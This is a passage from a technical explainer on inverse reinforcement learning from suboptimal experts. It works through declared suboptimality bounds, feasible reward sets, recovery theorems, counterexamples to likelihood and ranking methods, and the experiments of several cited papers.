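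A reconstruction shows where these reductions come from. Suppose the default rewards are all divided by four, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and policy iteration starts from the policy that takes whichever action pays more immediately (waiting if they pay the same). The optimal expert then always waits. The first weaker expert cuts in all eight intermediate states, and each later one cuts in one state fewer, which makes eight weaker experts. Calculating their gaps gives the following caps on the loss from cutting:

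| State of the forest | True loss from cutting | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Second youngest | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Third youngest | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Second oldest | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Youngest and oldest | 0.15 and 4.1 | 10 (no weaker expert cuts here) |

The caps are close to the true losses in states where at least one weaker expert cuts. No weaker expert cuts in the youngest and oldest states, so the general limit of 10 still applies there.

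These results depend on bounds that an analyst would not normally have. Poiani and colleagues calculated them from the true reward, which IRL is supposed to discover. In the reconstruction, doubling every bound would double all eight caps that are below 10. The general limit also depends on the scale of the rewards. It would be 40 instead of 10 with rewards of up to 4, and Poiani and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the default rewards.

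The plot also shows caps on individual losses, which are much easier to draw than a set of rewards in 20 dimensions. Poiani and colleagues prove that the product of these caps is an upper limit on the volume of the possible action losses. In the reconstruction, this limit falls from 10 billion to about 285, but the true volume could have fallen by a very different factor because both numbers are only upper limits. The caps follow from the theorem by arithmetic, so no result could have contradicted it, and the experiment is best understood as a worked example.

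### Rewards that weaker experts cannot exclude

If every action loss is zero, the left-hand side of each new inequality is also zero, so the inequality holds for any declared bound. The theorem therefore implies that every uninformative reward, including constant rewards, remains feasible however many weaker experts the analyst observes and however small their bounds are. Kim and colleagues also find constant rewards in their feasible set without an optimal expert.

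Shrinking the feasible set can increase the share of uninformative rewards, because it removes the informative ones. In the two-action example, rewards under which action 1 is better by at most 0.05 make up about 10% of the feasible set when the analyst observes only the optimal expert. Adding a weaker expert with a bound of 0.5 raises their share to 13%, and a bound of 0.1 raises it to 51%. With the 0.1 bound, an analyst who picked a feasible reward at random would more likely than not pick one that barely distinguishes the two actions. That is reasonable if the true difference is 0.05, but the weaker expert would leave the same set if the true difference were 0.001 and the declared bound were still 0.1.

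Weaker experts also leave the shaping component as ambiguous as before. It cancels out of the difference between the two experts' values, so the new inequalities contain ζ but not V. In the problem with ten states and four actions, weaker experts could cap all 30 action losses and still provide no direct evidence about the ten values of V.

The limits on rewards connect V to the action losses, but smaller losses restrict V less. In the two-action example, V = r₁ and r₂ = V − ζ, where ζ is the action loss. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V must lie between ζ and 1. If ζ is 0.8, V must lie between 0.8 and 1. A weaker expert with a bound of 0.1 rules out losses above 0.1, and at a loss of 0.1, V can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

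## What can be recovered when no expert is optimal?

Poiani and colleagues' limits on the action losses all depend on observing an optimal expert. In their 2026 preprint, Kim and colleagues study the case where every observed expert may be suboptimal. Their examples include robot operators of uneven skill and the human raters who supervise language models.

The analyst observes K experts and declares a bound ε_k on the suboptimality gap of each. A reward is feasible if it belongs to every expert's relaxed set:

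R(D) = { r : max r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every expert k }.

Here d_k is expert k's occupancy measure, and the rewards again sum to one. The best achievable return depends only on the reward, so the linear programme can use the same unknowns v for every expert.

In the two-action example, let Δ = r₁ − r₂, which can range from −1 to 1. Suppose action 1 is truly better, and one expert takes it 90% of the time, with a declared bound of 0.1 on its loss. If Δ is positive, the expert loses 0.1Δ, which is always within the bound, so all positive values are feasible. If Δ is negative, the expert loses 0.9|Δ|, so only values with Δ ≥ −0.11 are feasible. The feasible range is therefore −0.11 to 1, compared with 0 to 1 for an optimal expert.

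### The consistency assumption

Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward the analyst hopes to recover. They imagine an unobserved policy, called the target policy here, that is optimal under the true reward and has occupancy measure d*. The rewards to recover, or target rewards, are some or all of those under which the target policy is optimal. The assumption requires each expert's gap to be no larger than its declared bound under every target reward.

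How large the bound must be depends on which rewards the analyst wants to include. Suppose the true rewards are 0.55 for action 1 and 0.45 for action 2, and an expert always takes action 2. A bound of 0.1 is enough to include the true reward. Including every reward that makes action 1 optimal requires a bound of 1, because (1, 0) is one of them, and with a bound that large the expert's behavior rules out nothing. For the expert with the 90-to-10 split, a bound of 0.01 is enough to include the true reward, and 0.1 is enough to include every reward that makes action 1 optimal.

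The demonstrations cannot confirm the assumption, because checking it requires the unknown reward. Everything below takes it as given.

### When another expert shrinks the set

A new expert adds an inequality and removes none, so the joint set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks exactly when the new expert's gap exceeds its declared bound ε′ under at least one reward that is still feasible:

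ε′ < max over feasible r of (max r · d − r · d′),

where d′ is the new expert's occupancy measure. One way to calculate the right-hand side is to solve a linear programme for every deterministic policy, which means about a million programmes in the ten-state problem.

A second theorem gives a test that needs only counting. Let N be the number of state-action pairs that the earlier experts visit, and let α be the share of the new expert's discounted behaviour that falls outside those pairs. The set strictly shrinks if

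ε′ < α / N.

If the earlier experts visit 10 pairs and the new expert spends 0.3 of its behaviour elsewhere, a bound below 0.03 is enough.

To see why, suppose the reward is 0.1 on each of the 10 visited pairs and zero everywhere else. The earlier experts all earn 0.1, the most any policy can earn, so their gaps are zero and the reward is feasible. The new expert earns the 0.1 only 70% of the time, for a total of 0.07, so its gap is 0.03. A bound below 0.03 therefore excludes this reward.

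The threshold looks strict mainly because the rewards must sum to one. The average reward over 40 pairs is 0.025, so a gap of 0.03 is larger than the average reward per step. If each visited pair had a reward of 1 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.3.

An expert can fail this test and still narrow the feasible set. Suppose the first expert in the two-action example takes action 1 only 70% of the time and has a bound of 0.3, so every Δ from −0.43 to 1 remains feasible. The 90-to-10 expert visits no new pairs, so α is zero and the counting test never applies. Yet its bound of 0.1 raises the lower end of the range to −0.11.

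A smaller set isn't always more accurate. The 90-to-10 expert alone leaves a range for Δ of −0.11 to 1. Adding an expert who always takes action 2 and has a bound of 0.2 removes every reward with Δ above 0.2, all of which ranked the actions correctly. The share of surviving rewards that wrongly favour action 2 rises from 10% to 36%, and the worst of them, at Δ = −0.11, remains.

### What counts as recovery

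Kim and colleagues therefore measure something other than size. Their measure, called the recovery error here, is the largest gap that the target policy has under any surviving reward:

recovery error = max over r in R(D) of (max r · d − r · d*).

The recovery error is 0.11 for the 90-to-10 expert, and including the expert who takes action 2 does not change it. If the error is zero, the target policy is optimal under every surviving reward. If the error is small, every surviving reward is near the exact set, because Hoffman's theorem bounds its distance from that set by a constant times the error. The constant is hard to calculate.

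Recovery in this sense concerns only the target policy, so other policies may also do well under the surviving rewards. Constant rewards always survive, and they make every policy optimal. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove a related result in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. A reward learned from an optimal expert can make the expert's policy optimal while giving equal returns to two other policies, even if one of those is far worse than the other under the true reward.

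An agent trained on a surviving reward may therefore behave quite differently from the target policy. Kim and colleagues show that this can't happen if the recovery error is zero, the target policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope that no other policy shares, and the chosen reward lies strictly inside the exact set. The target policy's occupancy measure is then the only optimal one. But even with zero recovery error, the chosen reward may lie on the set's boundary, where the constant rewards are.

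### When the experts are close to the target policy

The more straightforward of the two recovery theorems bounds the error by how close the experts come to the target policy:

recovery error ≤ min over mixtures of { ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε }.

A mixture is a weighted average of the experts. Its occupancy measure d and bound ε are the averages of the experts' occupancy measures and declared bounds, using the same weights. The distance ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between d and d* over all state-action pairs.

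The proof has two steps. For a fixed reward, the gap is linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture's gap is at most the average of the declared bounds. Moving from the mixture to the target policy then changes the return by at most the distance between them times the largest reward, which is at most 1.

For the 90-to-10 expert, the distance is 0.2 and the bound is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.3. The actual error is 0.11. Both occupancy measures sum to one, so any extra occupancy one policy has on some pairs is offset by less on others. With nonnegative rewards, we can therefore use half the distance instead of all of it, which gives a derived guarantee of 0.2.

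Mixing experts often gains nothing over using the best one. Suppose ten experts face ten equally likely decisions, and each errs on a different one. Each expert is 0.2 away from the target policy, and so is an equal mixture of them, because it errs on every decision one time in ten. A short derivation shows that in any one-step problem with a deterministic target policy, the best mixture is no closer than the best single expert. Mixing can help over several steps, since one expert may visit a state too often and another too rarely.

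### Coverage without a close expert

The other recovery theorem is more ambitious. Kim and colleagues describe it as requiring sufficient coverage and no near-optimal demonstrator. Fix an error level δ, and call a reward bad if the target policy's gap under it exceeds δ. For every bad reward r̃, the theorem requires some expert k and some reference reward r′, under which the target policy is optimal, such that

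(r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ (expert k's gap under r′) ≤ ε_k.

If this holds for every bad reward, the recovery error is at most δ.

Expert k's gap under the bad reward r̃ is the target policy's own gap, which exceeds δ, plus the target policy's lead over expert k. By the left-hand condition, this lead is larger under r̃ than under r′, where it equals expert k's gap and is therefore at least ε_k − δ. Expert k's gap under r̃ thus exceeds ε_k, so expert k's declared bound excludes r̃.

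An expert who never takes the best action can still help. Suppose there are three actions with true rewards (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the target policy takes action 1. One expert always takes action 3, with a true gap of 0.25 and a declared bound of 0.3. The reward (0.3, 0.7, 0) wrongly favours action 2. Under it, the target policy has a gap of 0.4 and the expert has a gap of 0.7, far above the bound, so the expert's choice of action 3 is evidence against a reward that overrates action 2. With the true reward as r′, this bad reward meets the conditions of the theorem at δ = 0.05.

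The declared bounds have to be nearly tight for this to work. Together, the two conditions require the target policy to lead expert k by more than ε_k − δ under the bad reward. In the three-action case the lead is 0.3, and the bound of 0.3 requires a lead of more than 0.25. If the analyst had declared 0.5, the required lead would be more than 0.45, and the theorem would let the analyst use this expert against this reward only for δ above 0.2. Loose bounds weaken the guarantee no matter how much of the environment the experts cover. Kim and colleagues also show that finitely many experts suffice if the condition holds for every reward under which the target policy's gap is δ or more, but they do not say how many.

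The theorem's condition must hold for every bad reward, which is much harder to achieve than excluding one. If we add an expert who always takes action 2, also with a bound of 0.3, the two experts cover both inferior actions, and each excludes rewards that favour the other's action too strongly. Neither excludes (0, 0.5, 0.5), under which both experts are optimal and the target policy gets zero reward. The recovery error is 0.65, reached at the reward (0, 0.65, 0.35).

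The problem is general. For any state-action pair that the target policy never visits, let m be the largest share of discounted behaviour that the pair can account for under any policy. If the reward is 1 for this pair and 0 for all others, the target policy has a gap of m and outperforms none of the experts. The theorem's condition therefore fails for this reward, and the theorem cannot guarantee an error below m. In the three-action problem, m is 1, the largest possible gap, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

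A related derivation applies to the feasible set itself, whatever theorem one uses to analyse it. Under the same reward no expert's gap exceeds m. Mixing in a constant reward shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, so the analyst can dilute the reward until every expert's gap fits within the smallest declared bound. The diluted reward survives. Therefore,

recovery error ≥ min { m, smallest declared bound }.

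Correct bounds are at least as large as the experts' true gaps, so if every expert falls short by at least 0.2 and m is at least 0.2, the recovery error is at least 0.2, however many experts there are and whatever they cover. Adding one good expert can bring the error below 0.2. In the three-action problem, adding an expert who takes action 1 nine times in ten and action 2 otherwise, with a bound of 0.03, reduces the error from 0.65 to 0.033.

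These derivations limit the claim that coverage can replace a near-optimal expert. Bad experts can rule out particular wrong rewards, but the recovery error can be close to zero only if at least one expert has a small declared bound or m is small.

### Where a likelihood method goes wrong

Most earlier methods for imperfect experts return a single reward. Kim and colleagues compare their feasible set with two of these methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings. They prove that each method can have a constant error on data for which the closeness theorem guarantees that the feasible set's error is arbitrarily small.

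The maximum-entropy method assumes that expert k takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β_k Q), where Q includes a bonus for randomness. The inverse temperature β_k measures how reliably the expert picks the better action, from acting at random when β_k = 0 to almost always taking the best action when β_k is large. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, the analyst sets each β_k from the declared bound and then finds the reward that makes all the demonstrations together most likely.

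Their counterexample is a two-action problem with one good expert and many bad ones. Suppose the good expert is the 90-to-10 expert from before, with a bound of 0.1, and two bad experts always take action 2. The bad experts have bounds of 1, so they exclude nothing from the feasible set, and the recovery error stays at 0.11. The likelihood method, however, uses their choices as evidence. Action 1 makes up only 30% of the pooled behaviour, so with every β_k equal to 1, the method estimates that action 2 is better by 0.85.

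Improving the good expert hardly helps. If its split becomes 99 to 1 and its bound falls to 0.01, the feasible set's error drops to about 0.01, while the error of the likelihood estimate drops only to 0.71. (The figures in this example are derived from the construction, which is stated for general values.)

Giving the bad experts a lower inverse temperature β weakens their influence but does not remove it. With β = 10 for the good expert and 0.1 for the bad ones, the formula in the proof shows that about 200 bad experts are needed to produce an error of 0.5, and the proof places no limit on their number. Setting β to zero for experts with a bound of 1 would exclude them and avoid the failure, but Kim and colleagues require every β to be positive.

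Other methods learn the experts' reliability from the data. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, jointly estimate a shared reward and, for each expert, an inverse temperature and a bias in how the expert perceives the reward. They prove that the standard method, which treats all demonstrations as coming from one optimal expert, can only match the average demonstrator. On the Lunar Lander control task, with experts who were both noisy and biased, their method achieved 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for a comparable method without the expertise estimates.

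Learning the inverse temperatures alone would not fix the likelihood method in the two-action counterexample. Assuming action 2 is better, the two bad experts appear perfectly reliable and the good expert appears to choose at random. Assuming action 1 is better makes the good expert appear reliable and the two bad ones random, which fits the data worse. The bias terms could explain the good expert's choices as well as the bad experts'. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that several rewards can maximise their likelihood and that they cannot guarantee finding the true one.

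### Where a ranking method goes wrong

Ranking methods use the order of the demonstrations from worst to best instead of their frequencies. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX. An analyst ranks the demonstrations, and the algorithm fits a reward under which higher-ranked demonstrations earn more. Agents trained on such rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

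The counterexample for rankings has three actions and four experts. One expert always takes action 1, which is optimal. Two middling experts take action 1 occasionally, say 2% of the time, and action 2 otherwise. The fourth always takes action 3. The method receives three comparisons, in which each of the other experts beats the fourth. The winner mostly takes action 2 in two of these comparisons and takes action 1 in only one, so the fitted reward is (0, 1, 0), which gives the target policy zero reward.

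This construction is less damaging than the one for maximum entropy. It omits the two comparisons between the optimal expert and the middling ones, whereas T-REX's published loss sums over all pairs in a ranking. Including them changes the fitted reward to (1, 0, 0), which ranks action 1 first. This result is also a derivation. The data also include an optimal expert with a declared bound of zero, so the feasible set has no recovery error by assumption. The example still shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead, and a complete one may be unavailable when experts are good at different things.

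For ranking methods, Brown and colleagues' paper on automatic rankings gives a condition under which the trained agent outperforms the demonstrator. The condition is that the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds an error term for the agent's training plus 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the learned reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of more than 0.2, measured in total discounted reward. This condition assumes that the learned reward is accurate, while Kim and colleagues try to establish when the data make it accurate.

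### The grid-world test

Kim and colleagues tested their method in two experiments, which no independent group appears to have replicated. The first uses a 20 × 20 grid in which an agent starts anywhere and tries to reach one corner. The agent can move in four directions or take a fifth action, which teleports it if it is at the entrance of one of 20 portals. The target policy uses every portal correctly. Each expert knows only some of the portals and follows the best route that doesn't use the others.

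In one version, expert k knows the first k portals, so the experts improve and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, expert k knows only portal k, so skill stays the same while coverage grows. The analyst sees 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each expert. Kim and colleagues then select one reward from the feasible set, choosing the one that maximises the experts' average lead over a poor baseline policy. The error is the target policy's gap under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

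| Experts | Method | Error with 1 expert | Error with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The fall from 0.389 to 0.043 is the most interesting result because none of those experts knows more than one portal. Kim and colleagues say that their coverage theorem predicts it, but the derivation above suggests a different explanation. An agent in this grid can walk to a cell near the centre and repeatedly take the teleport action, which does nothing away from a portal. The target policy never does this, and m is about 0.61 for that state-action pair. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error below about 0.61, which is higher than any average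 error in the table.

Kim and colleagues also declared a bound of 0.1 for every expert, including the optimal one. With exact occupancy measures, the feasible set would then contain rewards with an error of at least 0.1 in both versions. The selected rewards had much smaller errors with 20 experts, so the selection rule must account for part of the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the constraints and selection rule together than for either recovery theorem.

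Two further choices make the comparison with maximum entropy hard to interpret. The baseline used β = 1 for every expert. In the two-action example, with rewards that sum to one, this implies that an expert takes the better action at most 73% of the time, but the grid-world experts follow fixed routes. A larger β could only have improved the baseline's fit, because mixing a reward with a constant reward reproduces the behaviour of a smaller β. It is unknown whether a larger β would also have reduced the error. Kim and colleagues also did not test a method that learns β, such as the one by Beliaev and Pedarsani.

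The error measure would also give a constant reward a perfect score of zero, although an agent could learn nothing from it. The selection rule avoids constant rewards whenever it can find a reward that separates the experts from the baseline policy, but the error does not measure how well the selected reward would train an agent.

### The arithmetic test

The second experiment applies the method to a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each task is an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and exponentiation. Each of five simulated experts uses one tool correctly and writes "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 tasks to score answers, replacing the strict inequalities of the linear programme with penalties for violating them.

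The next test measured how often the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over different numbers of experts and 10 runs, the success rate was 70.2% for the feasible-set method and 32.3% for maximum entropy, compared with 50% for guessing. The feasible-set method's success rate rose from 63.7% with one expert to 75.2% with five.

Kim and colleagues used this win rate as a proxy because training another model on the learned scores would have introduced its own errors. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model trained on the scores would use the tools correctly. The 200 validation tasks also come from the same artificial family as the training tasks, and the experts' mistakes all take the same form.

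The two methods did not receive the same information, either. The feasible-set method also received a baseline answer for each task, with "unknown" in place of every tool, and its objective rewarded the model for scoring the experts above that baseline. This was direct evidence that "unknown" is a poor answer. Maximum entropy received only the answers of the experts, who wrote "unknown" most of the time. The feasible-set method already reached 63.7% with a single expert, when there are no sets to intersect, so the baseline answers may explain much of its advantage. Giving them to both methods would separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of the method.

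## Where do the declared bounds come from, and what if they are wrong?

The results for suboptimal experts all take the declared bounds as given. A bound limits how much return an expert loses, but return is a sum of the rewards the analyst is trying to find. A racing team therefore seems to need the reward function before it can declare that a driver loses at most 0.1.

Fixing the scale of the reward doesn't remove this circularity. To convert a loss of 0.1 per step to the scale that Kim and colleagues use, the team must divide by the sum of all the rewards, which it doesn't know. With 40 state-action pairs, the converted loss is 0.025 if the average reward is 0.1 and about 0.003 if the average is 0.9.

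### Bounds that don't require the reward

Poiani and colleagues give three cases in which the analyst can calculate a bound without knowing the reward. In the first, the weaker expert is optimal for the same reward but under different transition probabilities. In the second, the weaker expert is optimal under a different discount factor γ′. In the third, the weaker expert's policy is close to the optimal one. The first and third formulas use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. At γ = 0.9, where a bound of 10 excludes nothing, the published formulas give:

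| Known difference | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Excludes nothing when |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities differ by at most x | 180x | x is 0.056 or more |
| The weaker expert's discount factor is γ′ | 20 × \|0.9 − γ′\| / (1 − γ′) | γ′ is at most 0.8 or at least 0.933 |
| Policies differ by at most x in every state | 10x | x is 1 or more |

The first formula, 2γx/(1 − γ)² in general, comes from comparing how each policy performs in the two environments. The weaker expert is optimal in its own environment, so the optimal expert's policy can do no better there. The weaker expert's loss is therefore at most the sum of two differences in value, one for each policy between the two environments. Future rewards are worth at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, so a transition error of x changes the value by at most γx/(1 − γ) per step. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 −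 γ).

That calculation is very pessimistic. In the forest-management problem, suppose a manager learned the job where the yearly probability of fire was 0.13 instead of 0.1. The L1 distance is 0.06, because the chance of a fire rises by 0.03 and the chance of no fire falls by 0.03. The formula gives a bound of 10.8, which excludes nothing. But with the rewards used in the earlier reconstruction, the best policy is to wait in every state at either fire risk, so this manager loses nothing.

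The discount-factor formula gives a bound of 10 when the weaker expert uses 0.8 instead of 0.9, but the same proof supports a bound of 5. When rewards are zero or more, lowering the discount factor can never raise a policy's value, so only one of the two changes in value can add to the loss. A similar argument halves the first formula, to 90x. The bound of 5 can't fall much further, as the following example shows. An expert with a discount factor of 0.8 can choose either a reward of 1 for three steps followed by nothing, or nothing for four steps followed by a reward of 1 at every step forever. The expert values the two options at 2.44 and 2.05 and takes the first. At 0.9 they are worth 2.71 and 6.56, so the expert loses 3.85.

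The third formula is wrong in general. Its proof assumes that the expert's policy and the optimal policy lead to the same next states, but a small difference in behaviour can have lasting effects. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 1, but one keeps the agent where it is and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 for ever. At γ = 0.9, the optimal expert stays and gets a return of 10. An expert who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time differs from the optimal policy by x = 0.1, so the published bound on the loss is 1. That expert's return is 6.9, a loss of 3.1. The performance difference lemma gives a correct bound of x/(2(1 − γ)²), or 50x, which is 5 in this case. If the expert errs 10% of the time, the bound reaches 10, the largest possible loss, and so excludes nothing.

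Even a corrected formula would not shrink the feasible set. A valid bound derived only from the distance between two policies holds for every reward between 0 and 1, so it excludes none of them. The analyst already knew both policies, and measuring the distance between them adds no information about the reward. If the published formula excludes a reward, it does so by mistake, and in the example above it excludes the true one.

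The other two cases do contain information, because they assume that the weaker expert is optimal for the same reward under its own conditions. An analyst who believes this can impose it directly instead of deriving a bound from it. For instance, optimality at a discount factor of 0.8 is also a set of linear inequalities. Every reward that satisfies both these inequalities and the optimal expert's also satisfies the derived bound, so the direct approach always gives a feasible set no larger than the one the bound gives.

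### Bounds that are too large or too small

A bound that is too small excludes the true reward from the feasible set, while one that is too large loses some of the information the expert could have provided.

In the two-action example, let the true rewards be 0.9 and 0.3. The optimal expert takes action 1, and a weaker expert takes action 2 and loses 0.6. Declaring a bound of 0.6 on that loss leaves a feasible area of 0.42. Declaring 0.8 leaves 0.48, only slightly less than the 0.5 left by the optimal expert alone. Declaring 0.4 leaves the smallest area, 0.32, but excludes the true reward, so an analyst who preferred smaller feasible sets would choose the wrong bound.

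This analyst could not detect the error from the calculation. The feasible set is never empty, however wrong the bounds are, because constant rewards give every expert a gap of zero and therefore satisfy any set of upper bounds.

An exact gap is easier to contradict than an upper bound. Poiani and colleagues consider an analyst who knows that a weaker expert's loss equals ξ in every state. If this expert is deterministic and never takes the optimal expert's action, each of its mistakes must have an action loss of exactly (1 − γ)ξ, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5. If the two experts behave identically in even one state, no reward fits, and the analyst learns that the claimed gap was wrong. However, hardly anyone could know a gap that precisely.

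Adding experts raises the risk of excluding the true reward, because one bound that is too small is enough to exclude it. If each bound has a 95% chance of being large enough, and the errors are independent, the true reward stays in the feasible set for 20 experts only 36% of the time. Part of the apparent gain in precision from adding experts may therefore come from bounds that are too small.

If every declared bound is positive, the damage is limited, because some mixture of the true reward and a constant reward fits the bounds and still ranks every policy correctly. In the two-action example, the declared bound of 0.4 excludes (0.9, 0.3) but allows (0.8, 0.4). The set understates how much the choice matters, but it still contains a reward with the right ranking. Standard IRL treats the expert as optimal, which amounts to declaring a bound of zero. When the expert is flawed, this is the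 most damaging version of the error because no such mixture fits.

Even so, an underestimate can make the correct ranking rare among the surviving rewards. Suppose action 1 is better by 0.1 and neither of two experts is optimal. The first is the earlier 90-to-10 expert, with a bound of 0.1, and the second always takes action 2. If the second expert's bound is correctly set to 0.1, 53% of the surviving rewards wrongly rank action 2 higher, measured along the line where the rewards sum to one. If that bound is set to 0.02, the share is 85%.

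These examples favour generous bounds, but when no expert is optimal, the smallest declared bound limits how accurate recovery can be. An analyst who doubles every bound to be safe may therefore double the error that the data cannot remove.

### Tuning the bounds

Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as tuning parameters. The analyst starts with mild values and gradually lowers them while monitoring validation performance and the penalties for violating the constraints. They call for more principled methods and list the need for known bounds as a limitation of their framework.

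The penalties are a poor guide to whether the declared bounds are correct. A constant reward violates no constraint at any bound, so a penalty can arise only because the algorithm also favors rewards under which the experts outperform a baseline policy. Lowering the bounds makes this preference conflict more with the constraints, whether or not the bounds are still above the experts' true gaps.

Validation performance could be more useful, depending on what the analyst measures. New demonstrations from the same experts would reveal sampling error, but they would have nearly the same occupancy measures as the old ones. A reward that meets the bounds on one batch would therefore nearly meet them on the other, whatever the bounds were. Scoring a reward by how well it predicts the experts' actions would be worse, because it would favour rewards under which the experts' mistakes are optimal and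 so push the bounds towards zero.

The signal has to come from something other than the demonstrations, such as race results or a judge who compares pairs of drives. A racing team can measure a driver's total score without knowing which actions produced it. Suppose the score is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, and a driver averages 0.85. No policy can average more than 1, so the driver's normalised gap is at most 0.15. If another driver averages 0.92 from the same starting positions, the gap is at least 0.07. The bound should then be between 0.07 and 0.15, apart from sampling error. (This interval is derived here from the definition of the gap.)

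Comparisons provide less information because they show who is better but not by how much. Kim and colleagues propose adding known differences in performance as further linear constraints. An analyst could instead hold back some of these differences and check whether the recovered reward reproduces them, which would at least catch a bound that reversed a ranking.

Kim and colleagues did not test the tuning advice in either of their experiments, and in both they measured success against behaviour already known to be optimal. In a real application, an analyst who had the optimal policy would have little need for the suboptimal experts.

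### Estimating skill from the demonstrations

Beliaev and Pedarsani avoid declared bounds. Their method, IRLEED, keeps the maximum-entropy model of behaviour but estimates each expert's inverse temperature β_i and reward bias b_i from the demonstrations. The bias lets an expert's reward differ from the true one, and the inverse temperature sets how erratically the expert acts on that reward.

The algorithm predicts how each expert would act under the current estimates and compares the prediction with the demonstrations. It adjusts each bias to fit that expert's behaviour, and adjusts the shared reward to fit all the experts, giving more weight to those with a high β_i. If the predicted behaviour earns more of the expert's perceived reward than the demonstrated behaviour does, the algorithm lowers β_i, because the expert must be more erratic than the current β_i implies.

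Fit alone cannot separate the shared reward from the biases in this model. The likelihood depends only on β_i times the sum of the shared reward and b_i, so adding any function to the shared reward and subtracting it from every bias leaves the likelihood unchanged. In the extreme case, the shared reward could be zero and each expert could have an entirely private goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise this problem and penalise large biases in the practical version of the algorithm.

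Using the penalty to resolve the ambiguity amounts to assuming that the experts' biases roughly cancel out. If every β_i is fixed at 1 and the penalty is small, a short derivation shows that the shared reward becomes the average of the perceived rewards, so a mistake that most of the experts share becomes part of the estimate. For example, suppose one expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, and two others choose action 2 with probability 0.9. The perceived reward of action 1 minus that of action 2 is 2.2 for the first expert and −2.2 for each of the others. The average is −0.73, so the estimated reward is higher for action 2, even if the two experts who prefer it are wrong.

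The grid-world experiment suited this assumption because Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five experts from the same behaviour model that IRLEED assumes, with random biases centred on zero. Across 121 combinations of bias and randomness, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. A harder test combined simulated demonstrations of two Atari games with recordings of human players, which had different colours and frame rates. IRLEED scored 17% higher than the same algorithm without the expertise estimates. These results are encouraging about performance, but Beliaev and Pedarsani did not examine whether the method recovered the right reward outside the grid world.

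An analyst could calculate each expert's gap under IRLEED's estimated reward and declare it as a bound. But the feasible set would then depend on the noise model, and Kim and colleagues introduced declared bounds to avoid that dependence.

### Can behaviour alone reveal how irrational an expert is?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

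Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the observed policy. Knowing the policy perfectly doesn't help, and watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards. If an agent doesn't know the reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss. In the two-action example, the safest choice is to randomise evenly, which can lose 0.5 out of a possible 1.

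The same conclusion holds in the feasible-set framework when the analyst knows no bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, only a normalised bound of 1 is certain to be correct, and it admits every reward. Declaring a smaller bound restricts the planner by assuming that it never loses more than a certain amount. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what counts as rational or desirable and cannot come from observation alone.

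A declared bound is a fairly weak normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants only to take exactly the actions observed.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions and always chooses the worst option.

For an expert who takes action 1, the third explanation corresponds to the reward (0, 1), and any bound below 1 excludes it. The first two imply a gap of zero, so no upper bound on that expert can exclude them. A second expert who behaves differently and has a small bound can rule out the second explanation. The first remains possible however many experts the analyst adds, because it amounts to a constant reward.

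Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not settle the matter. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Once the program can produce the policy, the degenerate explanations take only a few extra lines, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation, they argue, is longer because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

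The theorem is hard to dispute, but the argument about simplicity is less secure. Even if the realistic explanation is complex, the alternatives may be just as complex. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might work by representing what people want and how they fall short of it. The degenerate explanations would then have to include that program and would be no shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann present the simplicity argument as a conjecture and describe their support for it as mostly qualitative. The reversed explanation remains a problem either way, because it differs from the realistic one by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language could outweigh that difference.

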